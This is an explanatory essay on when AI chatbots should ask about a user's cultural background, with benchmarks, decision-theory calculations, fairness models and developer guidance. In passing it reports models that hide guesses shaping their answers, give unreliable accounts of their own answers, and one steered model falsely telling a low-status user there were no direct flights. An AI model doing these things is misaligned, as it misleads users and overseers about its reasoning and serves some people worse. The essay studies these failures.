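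This was a demonstration on one small, old model. Its uncertainty about Iran could also mean it knew little about the country, not that it failed to notice variation. Saha and colleagues leave open how to measure the other two abilities, which are the ones a model would use in conversation with Farid.

### Does any benchmark measure questions about culture?

No benchmark appears to measure how often models ask about a user's cultural background. The closest ones test whether a model can work out the background, or which background it assumes.

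*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) gave models past conversations with 60 invented people from six cultures, including Afghan, Maori and Nepali, followed by health questions. The conversations hinted at which customs each person followed or avoided, and a second model checked whether the advice suited those customs. A reply that only asked whether to involve the family in a decision would probably have scored badly, even if a careful nurse would have asked the same thing.

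In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) hid facts such as a user's religion or location in long chat histories, then asked models questions whose answers depended on those facts, such as which toppings to put on nachos. The relevant fact is always in the history, so the test rewards a model for finding it. Miao and colleagues also tested whether models could infer a user's country and apply it.

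*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) came closest to leaving out information the model needed. The researchers asked 32 models 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", in 12 languages without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of replies included answers that fit the United States, although such answers would have been right for the places in the test only 26% of the time. In 18% of replies, the judge found none of the expected answers. Some of those replies may have asked which country the user meant, but the researchers didn't count such questions.

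Given the general results, a model will likely answer Farid without asking a question first, unless its developer has told or trained it to ask. Those results don't measure how often models ask about messages like his. A model might ask more often when someone has died, because a mistake would be serious, or less often, because a question could seem cold. The language may matter too, since Claude asked about an ambiguous message in German but not in Italian.

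The general results also do not show what a model would ask. VagueBench's rates count any clarifying question, so a model that asked every bereaved user for their religion could score as well as one that asked about the timing of the burial.

The model would also have to use Farid's reply about the burial when writing the plan, or asking would not help him. CCBENCH gives reason to doubt that it would. When Varadarajan and colleagues told GPT-5.2 directly which customs a person followed, its advice accommodated only 22% of them, compared with 6.5% when it had only hints from past conversations. These figures are rough, because the model that scored the advice agreed with human annotators only 62–64% of the time.

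## When is a question worth its cost?

Training can make a model ask more questions, but its developer still has to decide which ones are worth asking. Under a simple rule from decision theory, the model should ask if the expected loss from acting on its best guess is greater than the burden of asking. The expected loss is the probability that the guess is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is.

Take the earlier example in which a user called Farid has a 69% chance of being Muslim. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the wrong funeral plan would cost him 20 points and answering a question would cost him 1. If the model assumes he is Muslim, the expected loss is:

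0.31 × 20 = 6.2

That is more than 1, so the model should ask. Now suppose Farid wants a recipe, and the model is equally unsure which units he uses. If the wrong units would mean a loss of 0.5 for him, the expected loss is 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.16, so the model should just answer.

The model shouldn't ask about the units, however uncertain it is, because the expected loss from guessing is at most 0.5 points, less than the 1 point lost by asking. It should ask about the funeral unless it is at least 95% sure, since a 5% chance of losing 20 points is an expected loss of 1 point. The invented numbers don't need to be exact, because the funeral question is worth asking unless answering it burdens Farid by more than 6.2 points, almost a third of the harm of a wrong plan.

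A common shortcut, asking whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed level such as 90%, would lead to the wrong decision in both cases in this example. A model that was 69% sure about the units would ask, and one that was 93% sure about the funeral would not.

### Unequal harms

The example assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that giving a non-Muslim family a Muslim funeral plan loses 5 points, because they would notice the mistake at once, while giving a Muslim family a plan for a funeral next week loses 60. The table shows the expected loss from each plan.

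| Probability that Farid is Muslim | Muslim plan | Plan for next week |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1.55 | 41.4 |
| 29% | 3.55 | 17.4 |
| 3% | 4.85 | 1.8 |

Even when the probability that Farid is Muslim is only 29%, the plan that assumes he is remains the safer choice. So the "best guess" in the rule has to mean the plan with the lowest expected loss, which isn't always the plan for the most likely background.

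In all three rows, even the better plan loses more than 1 point, so the model should ask. At 69%, the question is worth 1.55 points, down from 6.2, because the model would already choose the plan that avoids the worst mistake. At 3%, it is still worth asking, even though the model is 97% sure that Farid isn't Muslim.

Given these harms, it is worth asking anyone whose chance of needing an early burial is between about 1.7% and 80%. That includes some people called James. When one mistake is far worse than the other, it can be worth asking nearly everyone who reports a death, which is also fairer than asking only people with names like Farid's.

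### Unreliable probabilities

The rule depends on a probability, and a model's estimate of it may be wrong, but the error often doesn't change whether the model should ask. Dasanaike found that GPT-4o's confidence was off by an average of 16 percentage points. Even if the 69% were off by that much in either direction, the expected loss with equal harms would be between 3 and 9.4 points, and the model should still ask.

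Errors in the model's probability estimate matter more when it is nearly certain. Suppose it treats Farid's Arabic greeting as strong extra evidence and raises the probability from 69% to 96%. The expected loss is then 0.8 points, so the model wouldn't ask. But if the greeting adds nothing to what his name already suggests, the probability should have stayed at 69%, and the model has skipped a question worth 6.2 points.

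A model's stated confidence can be a poor substitute for a measured probability. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, worse than the 33% expected from random guessing, but its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. If the models used these confidence figures to decide when to ask, DeepSeek would ask too rarely and Claude too often. For five of the six models, higher confidence didn't mean a better chance of being right. Lee used only three texts, and the 17-year-old's was unusually formal, so the study can't show how common such errors are.

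A model's confidence can also be less reliable for some groups. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) added a sentence about the patient's religion or sexual orientation to 2,364 medical exam questions. It measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same answer over ten attempts. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, confidence became a worse guide to correctness in all nine models. Religion alone had smaller and less consistent effects. A rule that uses confidence to decide when to ask could therefore work worse for some users, even if the developer had checked that confidence was reliable on average.

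Asking Farid about his background can't correct a model's mistakes about the customs. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of culturally specific facts, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A model could learn that Farid's father was Muslim and still confidently give Farid the wrong instructions.

### What an answer is worth

The question about Farid's funeral is worth the full 6.2 points only if his answer settles the matter and the model uses it. More generally, the value of information is the expected result after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a model estimate this in four steps:

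1. List the possible situations the user could be in, with a probability for each.
2. Score each possible action in each situation, and find the best action for now.
3. For each candidate question, imagine the possible answers, update the probabilities and find the best action after each answer.
4. Subtract the cost of asking from the expected improvement, and ask the best question if the result is positive.

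If Farid's answer reduced the chance of a wrong plan from 31% to 10%, the question would be worth 0.21 × 20, or 4.2 points. If his answer removed all doubt but the model acted on it only a fifth of the time, the question would be worth 0.2 × 0.31 × 20, or 1.24 points. The second case is plausible because models often fail to follow customs that users have stated. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, a question has no positive value as information if the answer can't change what the system believes, what it has permission to do or how good its options are.

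A question is also less valuable if the user can easily correct the model afterwards. Someone who gets the wrong units can ask for the right ones, which takes about as much effort as answering a question. If Farid could fix a wrong plan with a loss of only 2 points, the expected loss would be 0.62 and the model should go ahead without asking. But he can correct the plan only if he notices the problem in time, and he would probably notice an unwanted instruction to call a mosque sooner than a missing warning about early burial.

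In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) included such corrections in a similar method and tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with another model playing the user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, their method asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose with the other methods.

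### How well the rule works

In a second test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, an assistant planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, the method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. It did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked, so asking more doesn't guarantee a better result.

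Dong and colleagues tested their method in a guessing game with two levels of risk. The model earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease, and lost a fraction of a point for each question. When the penalty was 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best alternative, chosen after trying many settings, scored 3.65. When the penalty was 0.20, the method scored −0.96, worse than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing.

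With accurate estimates, asking shouldn't do worse on average than not asking, because the model asks only when its estimates show a net benefit. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. A developer can guard against this by checking whether questions improve the final answers enough to be worth asking, instead of relying on the model's forecasts.

Both methods also consider only one question at a time, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose Farid's plan would change only if his father had died abroad and his family needed an early burial. Learning only one of these facts might not change the plan, so the model could value each question at zero and ask neither.

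People seem to follow a rough version of the rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 120 people how they would respond to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Other scenarios involved more serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants were much more likely to choose a clarifying question when the request was ambiguous, and slightly more likely when a mistake would be serious. They were no more likely to ask with three options than with two. These were imaginary situations with obvious risks, whereas someone who has never heard of early burial may not realise that Farid's request is risky.

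### A majority, a minority and ten preferences

The rule so far applies to one user at a time. But a developer has to choose a policy for all users, and a question that helps a few of them takes everyone's time. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this trade-off with a mathematical model.

Users belong to one of two clusters, and each user has n yes-or-no preferences. People in one cluster start with "no" for every preference, and people in the other start with "yes". Each preference then flips with probability p, so users can differ from their own cluster. The chatbot knows p and the size of each cluster, but not which cluster a user belongs to. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility, or score, is:

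U = n − k − B

Each question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose each user has ten preferences, and each preference has a 10% chance of differing from what is typical of the user's cluster. If the two clusters are equal in size and the chatbot asks nothing, it has to pick one cluster and guess that every user has its typical preferences. On average, it gets nine preferences right for users in that cluster and one right for users in the other, so the mean score is 5.

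If the chatbot asks about one preference, it can assume that the user belongs to the cluster that usually gives that answer. This is right 90% of the time, and nine preferences are left to guess:

- If the cluster is right, the chatbot makes 0.9 mistakes on average, and the user scores 9 − 0.9 = 8.1.
- If the cluster is wrong, it makes 8.1 mistakes on average, and the user scores 9 − 8.1 = 0.9.

The mean is 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.38, so the question is well worth asking. A second question would lower the mean to 6.56. The second answer either agrees with the first or leaves the two clusters equally likely, so the chatbot never has a reason to change its guess.

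The result is different if 90% of users belong to one cluster. If the chatbot assumes, without asking, that every user belongs to that cluster, the majority score 9 and the minority score 1, so the mean is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.

Now suppose it asks one question of 100 users. Nine of the ten minority users give the answer typical of the minority, but so do nine of the 90 majority users. Someone who gives that answer is equally likely to belong to either cluster, and the chatbot has to break the tie:

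| Policy | Majority | Minority | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Ask once, resolve ties for the minority | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| Ask once, resolve ties for the majority | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.38 |

Asking nothing gives the highest overall average score but leaves the minority with very poor answers. One question can give both groups the same average score, but only if the chatbot acts on the minority's answers. If it breaks ties in the majority's favor, it makes the same guesses whatever users say, and both groups are worse off than if it had asked nothing.

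Asking a question can be worthwhile on average even when there is a large majority. With 30 preferences and a 5% chance of a flip, one question raises the mean from 25.8 to 26.2, because each answer reveals more about the user and helps with more guesses. But Park and colleagues find that if there are only a few preferences to guess, a chatbot maximising the mean should never ask, however predictable the clusters are.

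### Giving more weight to people with low scores

A developer who cares about more than the mean can give extra weight to people with low scores. Park and colleagues use a standard formula from economics:

W = E[U^(1−γ)] / (1−γ)

Here E is the average over users, and γ is the degree of inequality aversion. At γ = 0, W is the mean score. As γ approaches 1, the formula ranks policies by the product of all users' scores, and as γ grows without limit, only the worst-off users matter.

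Multiplying users' scores together shows how a moderate concern for inequality can favour asking. Suppose ten users each have their group's average score. If the chatbot asks nothing, nine users score 9 and one scores 1, so the product is about 387 million. If it asks one question and resolves ties for the minority, all ten score 7.38 and the product is about 479 million. Park and colleagues apply the formula to each user's actual score instead of the group average, so this example simplifies their method.

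Greater aversion to inequality (γ) can raise or lower the best number of questions. With 25 preferences, equal clusters and a 10% chance of a flip, the best number rises from four at γ = 2 to six at γ = 5, then falls to two at γ = 10.

Each question lowers everyone's score by one point, including that of the person who ends up worst off. At very high values of γ, the aim is to have as few people as possible score zero. With ten preferences and equal clusters, the chatbot does this best by asking nothing and guessing "yes" for half of the preferences and "no" for the other half. Only about 6 users in a million disagree with all ten guesses. If the chatbot asks one question first, nine wrong guesses are enough to bring a user's score to zero, and this happens to at least 12 in a million. Asking all ten questions would give everyone a score of zero.

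This is a weak argument against asking. The half-and-half guess gives users an average score of 5, compared with 7.38 after one question. It makes most people's answers much worse to spare a handful of people in a million. Moderate values of γ seem closer to what most people mean by fairness.

### The sushi test

Park and colleagues then applied their approach to 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as "yes" and the other eight as "no", and lowered the cost of a question from 1 to 0.3. A simulated chatbot asked about one kind at a time, starting with the most informative, and filled in the rest with the most likely answers.

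Four questions gave the highest mean score. The best number rose to nine at γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10. Greater aversion (higher γ) favored more questions here because asking all ten took only 3 points off the score, leaving everyone with 10 − 3 = 7.

But this result depends on how the chatbot guesses the answers it hasn't asked for. Everyone has exactly two "yes" answers, so a chatbot that asked nothing and guessed "no" ten times would make two mistakes per person. Everyone would score 8, so the scores would be as equal as if it had asked all ten questions, and higher. Asking everything is the best option at γ = 10 only because the chatbot's method of guessing rules out this policy.

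That policy would be useless in a restaurant because it amounts to recommending no sushi at all. Under this score, missing a favourite is no worse than suggesting something the person doesn't love. Whether the subject is lunch or a funeral, a developer needs to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before counting mistakes. The test also allowed only yes-or-no questions. Asking "Which two do you like best?" would reveal all ten preferences, and the score would be 9.7 for everyone if that question carried the same penalty as a yes-or-no question.

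### How much depends on the assumptions

Park and colleagues assume that the chatbot has accurate estimates of how common each cluster is. A real chatbot may not. In the example with ten preferences, a chatbot that wrongly treats the clusters as equally common will ask an unnecessary question, and the mean will be 7.38 instead of 8.2. A chatbot that wrongly treats one cluster as containing 90% of users will ask nothing, and the mean will be 5 instead of 7.38. The second error lowers the mean by almost three times as much as the first. It may also be more likely, because Dasanaike found that models tend to guess the largest group too often when groups share similar names. These are reasons for a chatbot to ask when its developer doesn't know who its users are.

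The model also subtracts the same number of points from every user for answering. If it subtracted 3 points instead of 1 from minority users, perhaps because they worried about who would see the answer, their average would fall from 7.38 to 5.38, still far above the 1 they get without a question. But for someone who could face persecution, the harm from answering could outweigh any benefit, so users need to be able to decline. Studies of how users react to questions have measured time and satisfaction, which don't convert neatly into points on this scale.

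Another assumption is that people differ from their cluster on each preference independently. But someone who has left a religion may differ on many things together. One answer can then be more informative, since a person who doesn't want prayers may not want the other rites either. Users also come from more than two groups. If Farid says that the burial has to take place within a day, a chatbot that classifies users only as "Muslim" or "secular" will infer that he wants the rest of a Muslim funeral, even if his family is Jewish. It asked about a need but then used the answer to silently infer his identity.

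Finally, Park and colleagues assume that the chatbot can ask about preferences but never about the cluster itself, because a cluster may have no clear name and people may not want to reveal theirs. This assumption matters a great deal, because an identity question would do better in the example. If users stated their cluster and lost 1 point for doing so, the chatbot would make one mistake on average and everyone would score 8, compared with 7.38 after a question about one preference. The identity question would lose this advantage if it took more than 1.62 points from each user's score, which is plausible for a question about religion.

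Asking about religion would also lose its advantage if one preference mattered much more than the others. Suppose getting the timing of the burial wrong loses 20 points and each of the other nine mistakes loses 1. Knowing Farid's religion would still leave a 10% chance of getting the timing wrong, so the expected loss, including 1 point for asking the question, would be 2 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.9. Asking about the timing would settle it and leave 1.62 expected mistakes on the other preferences, for a total loss of 1.62 + 1 = 2.62. The chatbot should therefore ask Farid about the burial, even if he minded both questions equally.

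## What can a model do besides guess or ask who the user is?

Asking about the timing of the burial is only one way to help Farid without guessing his religion or asking about it. A model can also write an answer that suits several kinds of family, state its assumptions, help first and ask afterwards, or use a profile he filled in earlier. No study appears to have compared these approaches on questions about culture, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

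### Asking only what the task needs

The shortest reply is a need question on its own:

> I'm sorry about your father. Does the burial or cremation have to take place within the next day or two?

Farid can answer in one word, without naming a religion, and the question works even if his beliefs differ from his father's. But he gets no help until he replies, and he may not know the answer. If he writes "I don't think so" when his father's tradition expects a burial by tomorrow, the question has done harm. The model could reduce this risk by adding that some traditions expect a burial that soon and that an older relative may know whether his father's does.

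### Covering the main cases

A model can avoid the wait by answering for each likely case:

> I'm sorry about your father. If nobody has confirmed the death yet, the first step is to call a doctor. The next step depends on how soon the funeral has to be. If it has to be within a day, the next step is to phone a funeral director and your father's religious community now and ask what paperwork they need today. If it has to be within a few days, you can ask a funeral director this morning for the earliest date and whether you can bring him home first. If there's no deadline, you can ask about the medical certificate today and leave the other decisions until tomorrow.

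Farid can use this answer without revealing anything. It is organized by deadline rather than religion, so three lines are enough for Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Christian and secular families. A list of religions would be longer and would still leave some families out.

The reply gets too long when several facts are missing, because the cases multiply. Three deadlines and three places of death (at home, in hospital or abroad) make nine cases, which is too many for someone to read on the morning of a death. A reply also can't cover every country's laws, so the model has to find out where the father died or keep to steps that most countries require.

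The model also has to know which customs matter. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write down the relevant customs before a second model answered the question. They tested this on 483 questions from SafeWorld, a collection of requests in which local norms matter. The notes raised the share of the second model's answers that mentioned at least one expected norm from 52% to 77%. Two human annotators found a similar improvement in a sample of 50 questions, from 51% to 73%.

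The researchers had trained the first model for this task, but the same model without that training already raised the figure to 73%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a model write the customs down first. Some may also have come from the first model's greater knowledge, since it was about twice the size of the second. On another set of questions, the notes barely changed how often answers mentioned an expected norm.

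The first model had to find the norms that fit a given cultural context. Farid's case is harder because the model would have to list customs from several traditions and pick out the differences that affect what he does first.

### Stating an assumption

A model can keep its answer short by choosing one case and naming it:

> I'm sorry about your father. I'm assuming he died in Britain and must be buried within a day. Could you tell me if either is wrong? I suggest phoning a funeral director and your father's religious community now to ask what they need from you today.

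Farid only has to reply if an assumption is wrong. The main danger is that he won't read the sentence that states it. Few people answered the questions that Google's health chatbot put inside long replies, and a statement that doesn't ask for a reply may be even easier to miss. The model should therefore put the assumption at the start of its reply and choose the one that does the least harm if nobody corrects it. For Farid, that means assuming the burial is urgent.

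Stating an assumption doesn't make it fair. If the model assumes that Farid needs to arrange a burial urgently but doesn't assume the same for James, it is still guessing from a name. Saying "Because of your name, I'm assuming your family is Muslim" would let Farid correct the guess, but it would also tell him that the model had singled him out.

The statement may also be incomplete. The sample reply mentions Britain and the deadline but not the assumption that Farid is responsible for the arrangements. A model can't list every assumption, so it has to pick the ones that would change the user's next step. It may also fail to report a guess that affected its answer, as models did when users asked whether their race had influenced a recommendation.

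### Helping first, then asking

Another reply starts with steps that almost any family in Britain has to take and ends with one question:

> I'm sorry about your father. If nobody has confirmed the death yet, the first step is to phone a doctor now. You can then ask about the medical certificate, which you'll need to register the death. Some traditions call for burial within a day. Does your father's? If so, I'll plan today around that.

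Farid can make the first call while he thinks about the question. Even if he never answers it, he has something to do and knows there may be a deadline. So this reply is the safest of the four that don't rely on a profile, at least when the country is known. Otherwise, the first steps might be wrong.

The closest test is Google's two-column health chatbot, which people found more helpful than ordinary Gemini. But the chatbot put its answer and its questions side by side, so we can't tell from this result how well this order would work within a single message.

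### A profile the user fills in once

Users can also provide information before they need help. CDT's *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit group, describes one existing form of this, instructions that users can edit in their account settings. If Farid had written there that his family follows Muslim customs, the model could reply:

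> I'm sorry about your father. I saw in your profile that your family follows Muslim customs, so I put the burial first in this plan. Is that right for your father too?

A profile saves the most effort on small, frequent choices such as units and date formats. In the earlier invented example, guessing Farid's units had an expected loss of about 0.16 points. If he loses 1 point by entering his units in a profile, the entry will have prevented a larger expected loss by the seventh answer that uses it. His preferred units also rarely change and reveal little about him.

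A profile is much less useful for funerals. Few people would think to write down burial customs in advance, and an entry from three years ago may describe a religion that Farid has since left. The entry also describes Farid, but the funeral is for his father. The confirming question in the sample reply deals with both problems, but it means the profile hasn't saved Farid from having to answer a question.

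Stored information can also turn up where the user doesn't want it. When the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, its memory feature led it to add a sign he hadn't requested. He had to tell it to remove the sign to get the picture he wanted. The information came from automatic memory, but a profile could cause the same problem, often less visibly.

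### Showing users what the model has inferred

A profile shows only what the user wrote, which may differ from what the model infers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that displayed the model's inferences about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation. Users could change those inferences and see a new answer.

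The model was Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model that is now obsolete. To read its picture of a user, the researchers added words such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of a conversation. At that point they recorded the model's internal activations, a list of 5,120 numbers. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

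p = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀)

Here each x is an activation, each θ is its weight, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Each probe separated one category, such as older adults, from the others. The training examples came from 13,900 conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics. On similar conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

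To change the model's picture of the user, the researchers trained a second set of probes and used their weights to shift the activations towards a category such as "college-educated". For each characteristic, they had the model answer 30 questions with the user set to opposite categories, then asked GPT-4 which answer was meant for which user. GPT-4 matched them correctly in 93% to 100% of cases. Some answers changed in substance as well as tone. The model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

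Nineteen people then used the dashboard to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, its guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). The lower accuracy with real people suggests that the invented conversations contained unusually clear cues.

Participants strongly wanted to see the model's picture of them (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0). But five said seeing it was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. Three got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

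Most of the participants were students or researchers, and the dashboard didn't cover religion or ethnicity. A label such as "Muslim, 69%" might be unwelcome to Farid on the morning his father died. Correcting it would also reveal as much as answering a question about his religion.

Later research has applied probes to newer models and to race. In tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, adjusting the activations corrected wrong guesses but didn't stop models from guessing, so a dashboard control that corrects a guess may work better than one meant to turn guessing off.

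The main controls in commercial chatbots instead let users edit text such as saved memories and written instructions, and many users don't know these controls exist. The controls also don't show what the model infers during a conversation. If Farid deleted a memory that he is Muslim, the model could still infer it from his name. Outsiders can't easily add a dashboard to a closed model, because probes need access to the model's activations.

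### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version already had a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

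KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises the main rules in a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on memories, past conversations, files and other context. A model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. It should never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction from the user.

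Some of the Spec's examples resemble the designs above. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

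In the example closest to Farid's case, a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions their severe peanut allergy. The Spec says the model should ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant about it without asking. By the same reasoning, a model that found an email from a parish priest in Farid's inbox should check with Farid before planning a Catholic funeral. The example helps less when the model has only Farid's name. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

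The Spec also limits what a model may conclude from a known identity. A user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. Applied to culture, this would mean that when a woman asks about an arranged marriage, the model shouldn't use her nationality to decide which side to take.

It also discourages needless questions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. The model should check with them once if they ask for a chocolate dessert, but not if they order cupcakes for their child's class.

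Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The emphasis on character presumably leaves Claude more room to judge whether a question would help Farid.

### What models have done so far

Published guidance describes what a developer wants, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says current models don't yet fully follow its guidance. In the VagueBench test, GPT-5.4 rarely asked questions, although OpenAI's guideline on clarifying questions was older than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about as rarely, so the two companies' different approaches didn't produce very different rates. However, the test counted only questions, and a model that stated its assumption instead would have been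 following OpenAI's guideline. The test also used models from before the October update.

Comparing a model's replies with and without Farid's name would be a better test of whether it follows the new rules than asking it why it personalised an answer. KIberblick suggests asking, since the Spec requires an honest explanation, but models' accounts of their own answers are unreliable.

### Can a model infer identity from needs anyway?

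Asking only about needs may seem pointless if the answer reveals the user's religion. Take the earlier example in which the odds that Farid is Muslim are 20 to 9, or 69%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of Muslim users in his position would say that the burial has to take place within a day, compared with 5% of other users. If he says yes, the odds are multiplied by 18:

(20 × 18) : 9 = 40 : 1, or about 98%

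An identity question would have told the model little more.

Farid still has more control over what he says, since he can answer yes without explaining why. The model also doesn't need to work out his religion, because the deadline is enough to plan the day. It can write, "Tell me if you'd like help with washing or prayers," and let him decide whether to bring up religion.

Suppose Farid is a Christian whose father was Muslim. A plan based on the burial deadline would still be right even though the model's 98% guess about him was wrong. The mistake would matter if the system saved "User is Muslim" and used it three months later. The system could avoid this by saving only that his father's burial was urgent, or by saving nothing.

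Farid has much less control over how the system uses his answer. He can't see what the model infers from it, and models can act on guesses they don't state. The company has to keep those guesses out of memory and out of messages to other people, and test whether they affect later answers. KIberblick reports that in one of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. Similarly, an email asking Farid's employer for leave can mention his father's death but not how soon the burial is.

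Someone in danger because of their religion may reveal too much by answering even a question about burial. A reply that covers the main cases is safer for them because they can use it without answering any questions.
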